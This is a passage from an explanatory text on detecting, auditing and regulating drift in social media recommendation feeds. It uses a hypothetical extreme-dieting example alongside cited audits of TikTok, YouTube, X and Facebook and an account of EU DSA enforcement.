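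Rosen's reason for withdrawing measures doesn't establish that the cause has gone. If a demotion is working, reports and harmful views should fall while it is on, so they could return to earlier levels even if the cause remained. Facebook could have switched each measure off for a random 1% of users first and compared their feeds with everyone else's. Shared posts would have blurred the comparison, as with a frozen model, but a clear rise in reports or harmful views in that group would have been a reason to delay the full withdrawal.

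### When to close an incident

The invented company should close the dieting incident only when the feed passes these four tests:

| Test | What staff need to find |
|---|---|
| Recovery | The share is at or below 2.5% overall, and has returned to its earlier level in the groups where it rose, including the most exposed users |
| Stability | With temporary measures off, the share doesn't rise over at least six retrainings and four weeks |
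| No new harm | Every other guardrail holds, and recovery videos have regained their views |
| Record | The file names the cause, the corrections and the people who approved them, with exact dates |

For the first test, staff need labels from people who don't know which videos the company has demoted. If the company measures recovery with the same classifier it used for the demotion, it will overestimate the recovery. In the earlier example, demotion cut the true share from 4% to 2.4%. The classifier would flag only 2.08% of views, and the usual adjustment for its errors would lower that to about 1.4%. The adjustment fails because the demotion reduced views of the videos the classifier could recognise but not of those it missed. The comparison of repairs at Target had a similar limitation, since the judge that raised the alerts also scored the repair.

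The second test has to span several retrainings. On the feed that drifts after a restoration, the share is 2.4% after one retraining, which is within the 2.5% limit, and 2.9% after two. Staff who checked only once would close the incident while the loop was still running. If the odds grow by 5% per retraining, the share doesn't pass the limit until the fifth retraining. At 2% growth, it takes twelve, so staff should check which way the share is moving as well as its level. The test must also last at least four weeks, because a model that updates every ten minutes completes six updates in an hour.

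Distinguishing 2.4% from 2.0% takes about 21,000 labelled views in each period. If the company can't label that many, it should keep the incident open longer and pool labels from several weeks.

Staff should end a demotion for a random group before ending it for everyone. If the share rises in that group, the company can either keep looking for the cause or make the demotion permanent, with an owner and a review date. It shouldn't close the incident while a supposedly temporary demotion is still holding the share down.

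The third test includes whatever has replaced the dieting videos. If the feed now shows the same teenagers videos that promote steroids, the share of dieting videos has returned to normal but the teenagers may be no better off. A survey of the most exposed users can help find such a substitution, since the written definition won't cover it.

Other teams also need the dates in the record. While Facebook's emergency measures were in force, researchers were running an experiment that compared its usual ranking with a chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the measures changed the usual ranking partway through the experiment and may account for a considerable part of the difference in exposure to untrustworthy sources. According to Jackson, the researchers who ran the experiment stand by their results. On the invented feed, a demotion applied to live users but not to the frozen-model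 group would distort the comparison between them in the same way. The record should therefore state which groups each measure covered and when staff switched it on and off.

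## Testing a recommender from outside

Suppose a university suspects that the hypothetical feed is showing more videos about extreme dieting. Its researchers can't read the company's change logs or run a frozen copy of the model, but they can set up test accounts, ask users to donate their data, or obtain data from the platform.

| Method | What it can establish | Main costs | How a platform's change can mislead |
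|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the feed responds to a particular behaviour | Maintaining scripts and labelling videos | If the website stops recording likes, the recommender seems to ignore them |
| Donated data | What real people were shown | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their privacy | If a filter fails, volunteers' tastes seem to have changed |
| Platform data | What people post and how much attention it gets | Fees, applications and download limits | If the company counts views differently, posts seem to have gained or lost viewers |

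### Test accounts

A test account is an automated or scripted account that auditors use to see what a recommender shows. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, used them in pairs:

1. They created two new accounts and gave both the same script, except for one action. One account might like every video with a hashtag about food, games or pets, for example, while the other only watched.
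2. Both accounts went through 250 recommended videos at the same time.
3. The script recorded each video's description, hashtags and number of plays.
4. The accounts repeated this in three more sessions, about a day apart, and the researchers compared the two feeds.

Because the accounts run at the same time, a change that TikTok makes during the test should affect both. Any remaining difference comes from the action or from chance, and much of it can be chance. Even when two accounts behaved identically, the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. Auditors need to measure this background difference before they attribute any of the difference to a like.

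A test account shows only what happens to accounts that behave like it. If 5% of the invented feed's users get 42% dieting videos and everyone else gets 2%, an account that watches every video equally will probably see 2%. To find the problem, the university also needs test accounts that linger on dieting videos.

TikTok banned five of the test accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned test accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the test. After the audit, the researchers requested the accounts' records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The viewing histories were almost exactly right, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only the website, so likes may have appeared to have little effect on recommendations because the website didn't pass them to the recommender.

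### Donated data

Researchers can also recruit real users to request their own viewing history from the platform in the same way. These volunteers pass the history to the researchers, who identify and label the videos. Alternatively, researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records the feed as it appears, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter.

This method can reveal how exposure differs between people, but volunteers may not resemble other users. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* that it is also hard to keep volunteers active and to isolate one cause. If the share of dieting content in a volunteer's feed rises in January, a New Year's resolution or a model update could have caused it. Logs from many volunteers help because a fault like the one on Instagram Reels in February 2025 would appear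 in many feeds on the same day.

An extension can also change what people see. *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* (Becker, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers re-ranked users' X feeds in real time, independently of the company. According to Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, reducing hostile and antidemocratic content shifted people's feelings towards political opponents by more than two points on a 100-point scale. Such an experiment can show how a ranking affects people, but not whether X has changed its own ranking method.

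### Platform data

Many platforms offer an API, an interface through which software can request data. Researchers apply for access, choose a period and the accounts or search terms to study, download the posts with their view and like counts, and label them. This data can show whether creators are uploading more dieting videos, but usually not which users received them or why. Mosnar and colleagues therefore regard API data as suitable for studying content but not the algorithm. Researchers generally can't get records of what people were shown unless the company cooperates or they have a legal right to request them.

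### Repeated audits of YouTube

Tomlein and colleagues repeated part of an audit that Hussein, Juneja and Mitra had carried out in mid-2019. Tomlein's team expected to find less misinformation because YouTube had since promised to reduce harmful conspiracy theories. In March 2021, they ran ten test accounts for each of five topics. They had each account watch 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it, playing up to 30 minutes of each video, and recorded YouTube's recommendations and search results.

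They scored each recommended video 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked misinformation and 0 if it did neither. The table gives the average score for the top six recommendations near the end of the first 40 videos, or at the equivalent point in the earlier audit.

| Topic | Mid-2019 | March 2021 | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | No |
| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 | No |
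| Flat Earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | No |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | Better |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | About 0 | Worse |

The overall average moved from −0.07 to −0.04, which could easily be chance. For vaccines, debunking videos fell from 29% of recommendations to 9%, and promoting videos rose from 1% to 8%.

This doesn't establish that YouTube's ranking had become worse on vaccines. The pandemic began between the two audits and brought many new videos about vaccines. Other topics changed too. The chemtrails results included a new Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title, and one very active channel affected the flat Earth results. The earlier audit also used a different method, with 20 videos per topic and a single run. The two teams may also have labelled videos differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Tomlein's team scored 0.82 among themselves but 0.69 against the earlier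 team's labels.

Comparisons within the 2021 audit are more reliable. The share of recommendations promoting misinformation rose from 14% to 43% after accounts watched the 9/11 conspiracy videos, then fell to 13% after they watched the debunking videos. A run took about five days, so a change at YouTube is unlikely to have caused both the rise and the fall.

*Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2023) extended this work. People had labelled only 2,914 of the 17,405 videos that the accounts encountered, so the researchers trained a classifier to label the rest. They again found no significant improvement since 2019. The study used the same videos, so it widened the coverage of March 2021 but didn't add a third date. The classifier was 82% accurate, which leaves considerable room for error when only about 8% of the hand-labelled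 videos promoted misinformation.

### Repeating TikTok audits in 2025

Mosnar and colleagues carried out their TikTok audit in January and February 2025 to see whether older findings still held. Several did not:

| | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between accounts that behave identically | 35% | 10% |
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Watching for longer | Little extra effect beyond 75% of a video | A strong effect at four times its length |

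TikTok's recommender may well have changed, but there are other explanations. In some earlier tests, the accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. The missing likes and follows on the website could also account for part of the difference. The choice of measure mattered too. Location had a very large effect under a strict comparison of hashtags, but under a looser one, accounts in different countries still had feeds about 65% alike, compared with 80% to 90% for accounts in the United States.

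The replication took about nine person-months over five months. One earlier team had published incomplete code, another team's code was inaccessible, and TikTok changed the structure of its pages several times during the work. By 2026, researchers had turned to narrower subjects, as in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026).

Some changes happen too slowly for a single audit to detect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a decline in news visibility over several years to changes in ranking. A test lasting a few weeks would show only how visible news was at that time.

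### The break in engagement on X

On 13 July 2024, Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed Donald Trump for president. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared engagement with Musk's posts and with those of other prominent political accounts between 1 January and 25 October. They used CUSUM, the running-total method described earlier, to find when engagement changed, and the change coincided with the endorsement.

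| | Musk's account | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 1.52 times |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 1.34 times |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 1.24 times |

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes an analysis that subtracted the change in views for other accounts from the change for Elon Musk's, a method called difference-in-differences. Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million views beyond the general rise. A second comparison covered 56,184 posts by popular Republican and Democratic accounts. Republican accounts gained 952,300 additional views, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties.

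The method assumes that Musk's view counts would otherwise have changed in step with those of the other accounts. That is doubtful, because someone tried to assassinate Trump the same day and the endorsement made Musk part of the news. Retweets per view also rose, by about 42% for Musk and 61% for the others. An unusually interested audience could produce such a rise without any change to the ranking, but a change that made the ranking better at finding sympathetic readers could produce it too.

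A deliberate boost is plausible. Graham and Andrejevic cite reports that around 80 engineers worked to increase the reach of Musk's posts in 2023. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) found that about half the posts in X timelines came from accounts the user didn't follow, so the ranking strongly influences views. But Graham and Andrejevic say nobody can be certain of the cause without access to X's systems, and X's restrictions limited the data they could collect.

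If test accounts that followed nobody had already been running in early July, they could have shown whether X began recommending Musk's posts more often. An increase wouldn't prove that someone changed a setting, because people's reactions to the endorsement could have led the model to predict more engagement with his posts and recommend them more widely.

### The disputed Facebook experiment

Random assignment doesn't remove this problem if the company changes the system during the experiment. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared consenting Facebook users who were given a chronological feed with people who kept the usual ranking. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower under the usual ranking.

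Facebook introduced its emergency measures during this experiment. Bagchi and colleagues measured a 24% fall in untrustworthy sources' share of news views, beginning on 3 November, and argue that this fall may explain a considerable part of the difference.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, which puts the usual ranking at 59.1. The two periods overlap for 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and didn't affect the chronological feed, the usual ranking without them would have been at

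59.1 / (1 − 0.24 × 51/91) ≈ 68

On these assumptions, the usual ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been about 32% instead of 41%.

The calculation is only a guide because the two teams measured different things. Bagchi's team counted links to news sites with poor ratings for factual reporting, while the experimenters counted posts from users with two or more reports against them. Bagchi's team got similar results with a second set of site ratings. They also note that a surge of false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

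Guess and colleagues had already written that a different ranking system might have produced different results. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, they acknowledged in their reply to the criticism that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm differently. They still stand by the study. Their results are sound evidence about the ranking Facebook used during those three months, but weaker evidence about its ranking at other times. Facebook had no duty to register its changes, although the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

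### Researcher access under Article 40

Article 40(12) of the DSA requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to public health or elections. Mosnar and colleagues rely on this provision to justify running test accounts, which TikTok's terms of service prohibit.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting this access. The fine also covered X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports these findings on research access:

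- X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of them.
- It rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, although their projects concerned risks within it.
- Its free interface supplied at most 1,500 posts a month. At that rate, collecting the 56,184 posts in Graham and Andrejevic's second comparison would take more than three years.
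- Successful applicants could collect 1 million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed.
- X's terms banned scraping, the automated copying of web pages, which the Commission considered necessary for studying X's recommender.

The other route, in paragraph 4, covers data that the public cannot see. The Commission's detailed rules for this route took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show independence from commercial interests, disclose funding, protect the data and explain why the project needs it. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing the data would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

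For the invented feed, the university could request the daily exposure share by age group, the number of users whose share exceeds 20%, and the dates of model releases. These data could reveal the 500,000 heavily exposed people whom ordinary test accounts would miss. Applying for them takes too long to provide early warning. Because the company produces the figures, the university should check a sample of them against donated histories.

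### Published ranking code

X published parts of its ranking code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again in 2026. The code helps auditors decide what to test. In the 2023 weights, for example, a reply counted for far more than a like or a retweet, which is a good reason to include replies in a test account's script.

Code is much less useful for finding drift. In earlier examples, an edited weight reversed the order of the cooking and dieting clips while the formula stayed the same, and four retrainings doubled the dieting share without any edit. Someone who compared the published code before and after either change would find no difference. They would need a dated record of every weight to detect the edited one, and the model's parameters and a sample of its inputs to reproduce what it had learned. A copy of the model could be out of date in ten minutes.

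Newly published code can reveal that a company has removed a filter or added a demotion. But outsiders can't tell from the code alone whether the company is running that version, so they should test whether the feed behaves as the code describes.

### A minimum design for a repeated audit

The university could audit the invented feed every month. At a minimum, it needs:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
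| Fixed script | Use the same ages, countries, actions, watch times and number of videos each month, and keep every version of the code |
| Fixed dates | Run in the first week of every month, with an extra run after any announced change |
| Controls | Run accounts that linger on dieting videos beside neutral ones, include identical pairs to measure chance, and label a random sample of new uploads |
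| Stable labels | Keep the written definition, and have raters relabel some old videos each month without knowing their earlier labels |
| Account check | Request the accounts' own records after each run to find bans and missing actions |
| Log of known changes | Record app updates, announced ranking changes, faults, new ways of counting views and major news events |

Twenty lingering accounts that each watch 250 videos a month give 5,000 views. By the earlier formula, 1,140 independent views are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. Having about four times that many leaves a margin for the fact that views from one account are not independent. There are fewer videos to label than views, because the same videos keep appearing. In the YouTube audit, 2,914 labelled videos covered 255,844 appearances.

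Parts of the script will have to change, for instance when creators adopt new hashtags. The university should then run the old and new scripts together for a month to tell how much of any difference in the results comes from the change in script.

Suppose that between March and June the share of dieting videos rises from 2% to 4% in the neutral accounts' feeds and from 2% to 3% among new uploads. If the recommender had only matched the change in uploads, these accounts would now see 3%. The university can report that the feed shows them more dieting videos than the extra uploads explain. It needs the company's records to find out whether someone edited a weight or the model learned the change from other users.

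## Telling people outside the company and giving them power to correct

A university that finds twice as many extreme-dieting videos on the invented feed can publish the result, but it can't make the company explain or correct the rise, as a regulator can. Auditors, users and the wider public have weaker powers, and none of these groups can count on hearing about a change soon after it happens.

The DSA gives EU regulators some of the broadest powers. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the strictest duties apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. About 10 million people use the invented feed each day. We assume that more than 45 million people in the EU open it at least once a month and that these duties apply.

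### What regulators learn under the DSA

Article 34 requires a very large platform to assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. It must consider how the design of its recommender affects those risks. The platform must do this at least once a year, and also before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request.

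Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it finds through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The measures it lists include testing and adapting the recommender and improving the detection of risks. The company sends the results of its assessment to the Commission and its national regulator once the report is complete.

Yearly reports are too infrequent to give early warning of drift. Suppose the invented company completes its assessment in January and the share of dieting videos doubles in February. By the time the next assessment is due, 11 months later, the feed will have shown more than 6 billion extra dieting videos. The duty to assess critical new functions might cover a planned change to the ranking, if the company judges the change important enough. It would not cover a rise caused by the model learning from clicks, because nobody deployed anything new.

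No article of the DSA requires a platform to report a recommender failure promptly, though the Act requires prompt notice of some other problems. Under Article 18, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or courts. Under Article 32, an online marketplace that discovers an illegal product must tell the people who bought it in the previous six months. Article 36 lets the Commission demand action and reports during a crisis that threatens public health or security, but only once the Commission knows about the crisis.

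EU cybersecurity law sets stricter deadlines. Under the NIS2 directive, a social network must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and a final report about a month later. A platform would have to report a serious outage, but it would not have to report that its feed was showing twice as many extreme-dieting videos while running smoothly.

Once the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand information, inspect offices and question staff. Article 72 lets it order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep any documents needed to check compliance. It can also appoint outside experts to help. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to comply and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

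The Commission's fastest tool is an interim order under Article 70. It can issue one during formal proceedings if users are at risk of serious damage and a first look suggests a breach. In April 2024 it threatened to use this power to suspend a rewards scheme in TikTok Lite, and TikTok withdrew the scheme in the EU two days later. A gradual change in a feed is much harder for a regulator to notice than a visible feature like this one, which the company could switch off.

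### The findings on TikTok's For You feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's main feed breaks the rules on both assessing and reducing risk. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of one type of content as a user interacts with it more. The Commission considers this harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image.

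One of its examples closely resembles the invented feed. If someone repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos, the algorithm treats this as interest and recommends more. Repeated exposure can worsen an existing eating disorder, according to a summary of the findings in the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*.

The Commission analysed TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to several requests for information. It also reviewed published research and interviewed experts in recommender systems, psychology and psychiatry, as the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV reported from the press release. An official said the investigation concentrated on mental health rather than radicalisation because the evidence on mental health was strongest, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. The public may not examine the Commission's file,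 although TikTok may, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence from the internal data is.

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) finds that TikTok's public 2025 risk report acknowledges the risk of "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for videos that break no rule but may harm people who watch many of them. The report groups this risk with several others, such as dangerous challenges, and gives the whole group a single rating of medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them.

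The lower rating rests partly on the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's main safeguard against repetition, which spaces out similar videos, applies to videos that break no rule. As Isola points out, removals therefore don't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The report also doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. A company that applied this method to the invented feed could report thousands of removals while the dieting share doubled.

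The Commission also criticises TikTok's safeguards. It considers that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed don't reduce repetition enough, and that the "not interested" button may not change what people see, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than explicit choices.

Pressing "not interested" can lower a clip's score without changing its rank. Suppose the invented feed scores each clip by taking the predicted chance that a user will finish it and subtracting twice the predicted chance that she will press the button. For one user, a dieting clip scores 0.45 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.43, and a cooking clip scores 0.35. After she presses the button on several dieting clips, the model raises the predicted chance that she will press it on the next one from 1% to 4%. That clip scores 0.45 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.37, so it still ranks above the cooking clip and she sees no difference.

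The Commission considers that TikTok should change the design of the feed. It suggests relying more on explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly.

Removing viewing time would probably have a large effect, since Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video influenced TikTok's feed more than any other action they tested. It might not end the loop, because likes and comments would still feed it, and Facebook's 2018 ranking is an example of the problems that can follow when comments earn the most points. Someone with an eating disorder may also press "like" on dieting videos or ask for more of them. Regular testing is a more dependable proposal because it would show whether any of the other changes had worked.

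TikTok rejects the findings. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture", and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

These findings are preliminary. TikTok can reply in writing or offer changes, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators. When Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) described the case on 24 November, it was still at this stage and TikTok had not been fined under the DSA. The Commission had opened the proceedings on 19 February 2024, more than two and a half years before it reached these findings.

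The same proceedings have produced other demands about recommendations. In February 2026 the European Commission said TikTok should adapt its recommender as part of reducing addictive design (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July the Commission said TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through For You. Both views are preliminary too.

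The November findings criticise how TikTok's feed normally works, not a sudden failure, so a duty to report incidents would not have exposed the problem. Regulators need yearly assessments to examine a bad design, and they need to be notified promptly when a feed drifts from an acceptable one.

### The order to preserve X's records

An investigator who starts after the fact depends on records that the company may have deleted. On 17 January 2025 the European Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep records of any changes to its algorithms through 2025, and requested access to some of its commercial APIs, as the Romanian channel B1TV reported.

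The order could preserve evidence that someone edited a weight, including who approved the edit. Graham and Andrejevic could not get this evidence when they found the jump in engagement with Musk's posts in July 2024. But the order came six months after that jump, so the Commission had to rely on a separate request for documents about earlier changes. A record of edits also doesn't cover what a model learned by itself.

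The timing was politically awkward because Musk was supporting a far-right party in the coming German election, but a Commission spokesperson said the step was independent of any political considerations. Nine months later, Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights complained that the case, opened in 2023, still had no final decision. He said users needed protection now, not in two or three years, as quoted in EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*.

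The Commission fined X in December 2025 over other matters and left the recommender investigation open. In January 2026 it extended its order to preserve records to the end of that year and widened the investigation to cover X's move to a recommender that uses Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. Such an order can protect evidence for years without correcting anything that users see.

### Britain, China and the EU's AI Act

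Other laws come closer to regulating changes to a recommender, but none would reliably alert a regulator to the rise on the invented feed.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the company must do | Does a learned rise from 2% to 4% trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | A yearly date, or a new function with a critical impact | Assess the risk and report to regulators | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | A planned significant change | Assess the change before making it | No, unless a planned change caused the rise |
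| China's 2022 algorithm provisions | A launch, or a change to the details on file | File with the internet regulator within 10 working days | No, if those details stay the same |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Report it, usually within 15 days | No, because ordinary feeds are not on the high-risk list |

The British rules are the most useful on testing. Ofcom, the communications regulator, asks certain services that test recommender changes on live users to also collect safety metrics, which should show whether a change would expose people to more illegal content. These metrics resemble a guardrail, but only for illegal content. Extreme-dieting videos are often legal, but the Online Safety Act places content that promotes eating disorders in its most serious category of content harmful to children. Ofcom's code asks services with a medium or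 high risk of such content to keep it out of children's recommendations, so the invented feed's 2.5% limit would be far too loose for children.

Ofcom can also require a company to demonstrate how its algorithms work or to run a test and supply the results, but someone there must first have a reason to ask.

China's provisions require providers to review their algorithms, data and results regularly, and forbid models that lead users into addiction. Services that could influence public opinion must register their algorithms and include a self-assessment. Providers must offer users either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. A provider that finds illegal information must stop its spread and report it, which is the closest these rules come to requiring providers to report incidents. The rules also require services to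 promote "mainstream" values, which gives the state a say in what content a feed prioritises as well as whether it works as intended.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act is a suitable model for reporting harm caused by recommenders, but it won't cover ordinary social media feeds. It will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, soon after establishing a link between the incident and the system. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social networks to the high-risk list, but the final law left them out. The list does include systems that target job advertisements and systems intended to influence how people vote. An ordinary feed isn't intended to influence votes, so it isn't on the list even if it affects an election.

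### How much power regulators should have

The main argument for giving outsiders more power is that a company that earns money from watch time loses revenue when it corrects a feed that people can't stop watching. In 2020 Facebook's chief executive declined to launch a fix for harmful reshares if it reduced engagement by much, and nobody outside the company knew enough to object. A regulator has no revenue from watch time to protect. It can also demand evidence that no university or user could obtain, and courts can review its orders.

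However, regulators are slow and may know less about a system than the people who run it. The European Commission took more than two and a half years to state a preliminary view on TikTok's feed. Its proposal that TikTok stop using viewing time could have effects that nobody has measured at TikTok's scale. A mistaken order would also be harder to reverse than a mistaken product decision, since the company would need official permission to undo it.

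Political misuse is the more serious danger. A government that can order a platform to show fewer dieting videos could use the same power against videos that criticise ministers. The Chinese provisions combine protection from addiction with official control over opinion in a single law. Even a regulator acting in good faith may look partisan if it investigates a feed shortly before an election.

Article 36 contains a sensible compromise. The Commission can require a platform to deal with a crisis, but the platform chooses the measures, and the requirement lasts at most three months unless renewed. A regulator could handle drift the same way. It could order the invented company to bring the dieting share back below 2.5% within a week, and let the company choose between a demotion, a cap and an older model. The regulator should not be able to choose the weights or single out lawful videos.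 Trade secrets are a weak objection, because officials can examine confidential records without publishing them.

### Independent auditors

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties, including those on assessing and reducing risk. The company must answer the auditor's questions and give it access to all relevant data and premises. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

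The auditor then gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend corrections in the report and say how soon the company should make them. The company has one month to adopt a plan for carrying them out. It may reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe what it will do instead.

Delegated Regulation 2024/436 requires auditors to reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. They analyse three risks before choosing their methods: that the company breaks a rule, that its own controls fail to catch this, and that the auditor misses it. Auditors can test algorithmic systems, for example through measurements and experiments, so they need not rely on interviews and policy documents.

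Auditors who visit once a year cannot examine every version of a recommender that keeps learning, so it makes more sense to check whether the company would notice a bad one. For the invented feed, the auditor could copy a normal day's logs and secretly add enough dieting views to raise their share from 2% to 4%. Staff would then run their usual checks on the altered copy. If no alarm goes off, the auditor has found a serious weakness without showing anyone more dieting videos.

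Auditors have the access and time to find such weaknesses, which is the best reason to give them more power. The main objection is that the company chooses and pays them, so an auditor that hopes to keep a large client may write a comment instead of a negative opinion. Another problem is that auditors check a feed against a written standard, so they can confirm that it meets a 2.5% limit even if the company set that limit too high.

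Auditors, like compliance officers, shouldn't be able to change or stop the feed, because they would then have to judge their own orders. But they should have a duty to warn the regulator directly if they find the feed exceeding a limit during an audit. The Commission can already demand information from auditors under Article 67, but it has to know what to ask for.

### What users can control

The DSA requires platforms to give users general information about a recommender but little about changes to it. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in its terms and conditions which factors matter most in its recommendations and why. It must also tell users about significant changes to those terms. If the model learns to show more dieting videos while using the same factors, the terms stay accurate, so the platform doesn't have to tell users. A platform that demotes a creator's video for breaking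 its rules must usually tell the creator why, but it doesn't have to tell viewers.

Buttons that let users reject recommendations, such as "not interested", may have little effect. The best-known older test is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a single button to YouTube for rejecting recommended videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for comparison, nothing. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

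| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend this channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube responded that its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That is reasonable for political content, but it doesn't help someone who wants to stop seeing dieting videos. The figures describe YouTube in 2022 and may be out of date. The Commission's criticism of TikTok suggests the general problem has persisted, although TikTok disputes that criticism.

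Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't profile the user. A Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose this option, Infobae reported. TikTok has 178 million monthly users in the EU, according to Social Media Today, so that would be roughly 356,000 people.

Low use might mean that people prefer personalised recommendations, don't know about the alternative or find it dull. The official's figure doesn't show which. Design can also discourage people from using the alternative. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and lasting way to choose a feed without profiling, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled one. Meta said it would appeal.

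A feed without profiling isn't necessarily safer, either. In the earlier example of a failed database, dieting videos made up 12% of the invented service's list of popular videos, compared with 2% of its personalised recommendations. A user who switched off personalisation to avoid them would see six times as many.

Users also have a right to complain about moderation decisions, including decisions to demote their posts. This matters to creators whose recovery videos a classifier has mistaken for extreme dieting. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to improve this process binding. People will be able to explain their complaint and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has four months to make the changes, so users may have to wait until the end of March 2027, almost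 three years after the Commission opened the case.

The argument for giving users more power is that they know things the company can't infer from clicks, and that they need no official approval to choose what they see in their own feeds. The company should therefore treat "not interested" as a strong instruction. On the invented feed, if a user pressed it on three dieting videos, the company could limit the topic to one in 200 of her videos until she changed her mind.

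Users can't supervise the whole system. Someone who gets 42 dieting videos a day can't know that most people get two, and the people at greatest risk may not want fewer. User controls should change only the user's own feed, because organised groups could misuse any control that affected other people's feeds.

### What the public can find out

The public receives much of the same material as regulators, but later and with parts missing. Within three months of receiving its audit report, a very large platform must publish the report, its risk assessment, its safeguards and its plan for following the auditor's recommendations. It may remove passages that would reveal confidential information, create security weaknesses or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator still get the full version, with reasons for the removals. Regulators also publish a yearly overview of the main risks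 across platforms. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) issued the second on 1 July.

Members of the public can complain to a national regulator, though they can't give a platform orders. Their evidence sometimes comes before an official finding. More than a year before the Commission's November announcement, Amnesty International's *France* (2025) described tests on TikTok with three accounts registered as 13-year-olds in France. Within 20 minutes, nearly all the videos in their feeds were about mental health, and up to half of the content was depressive.

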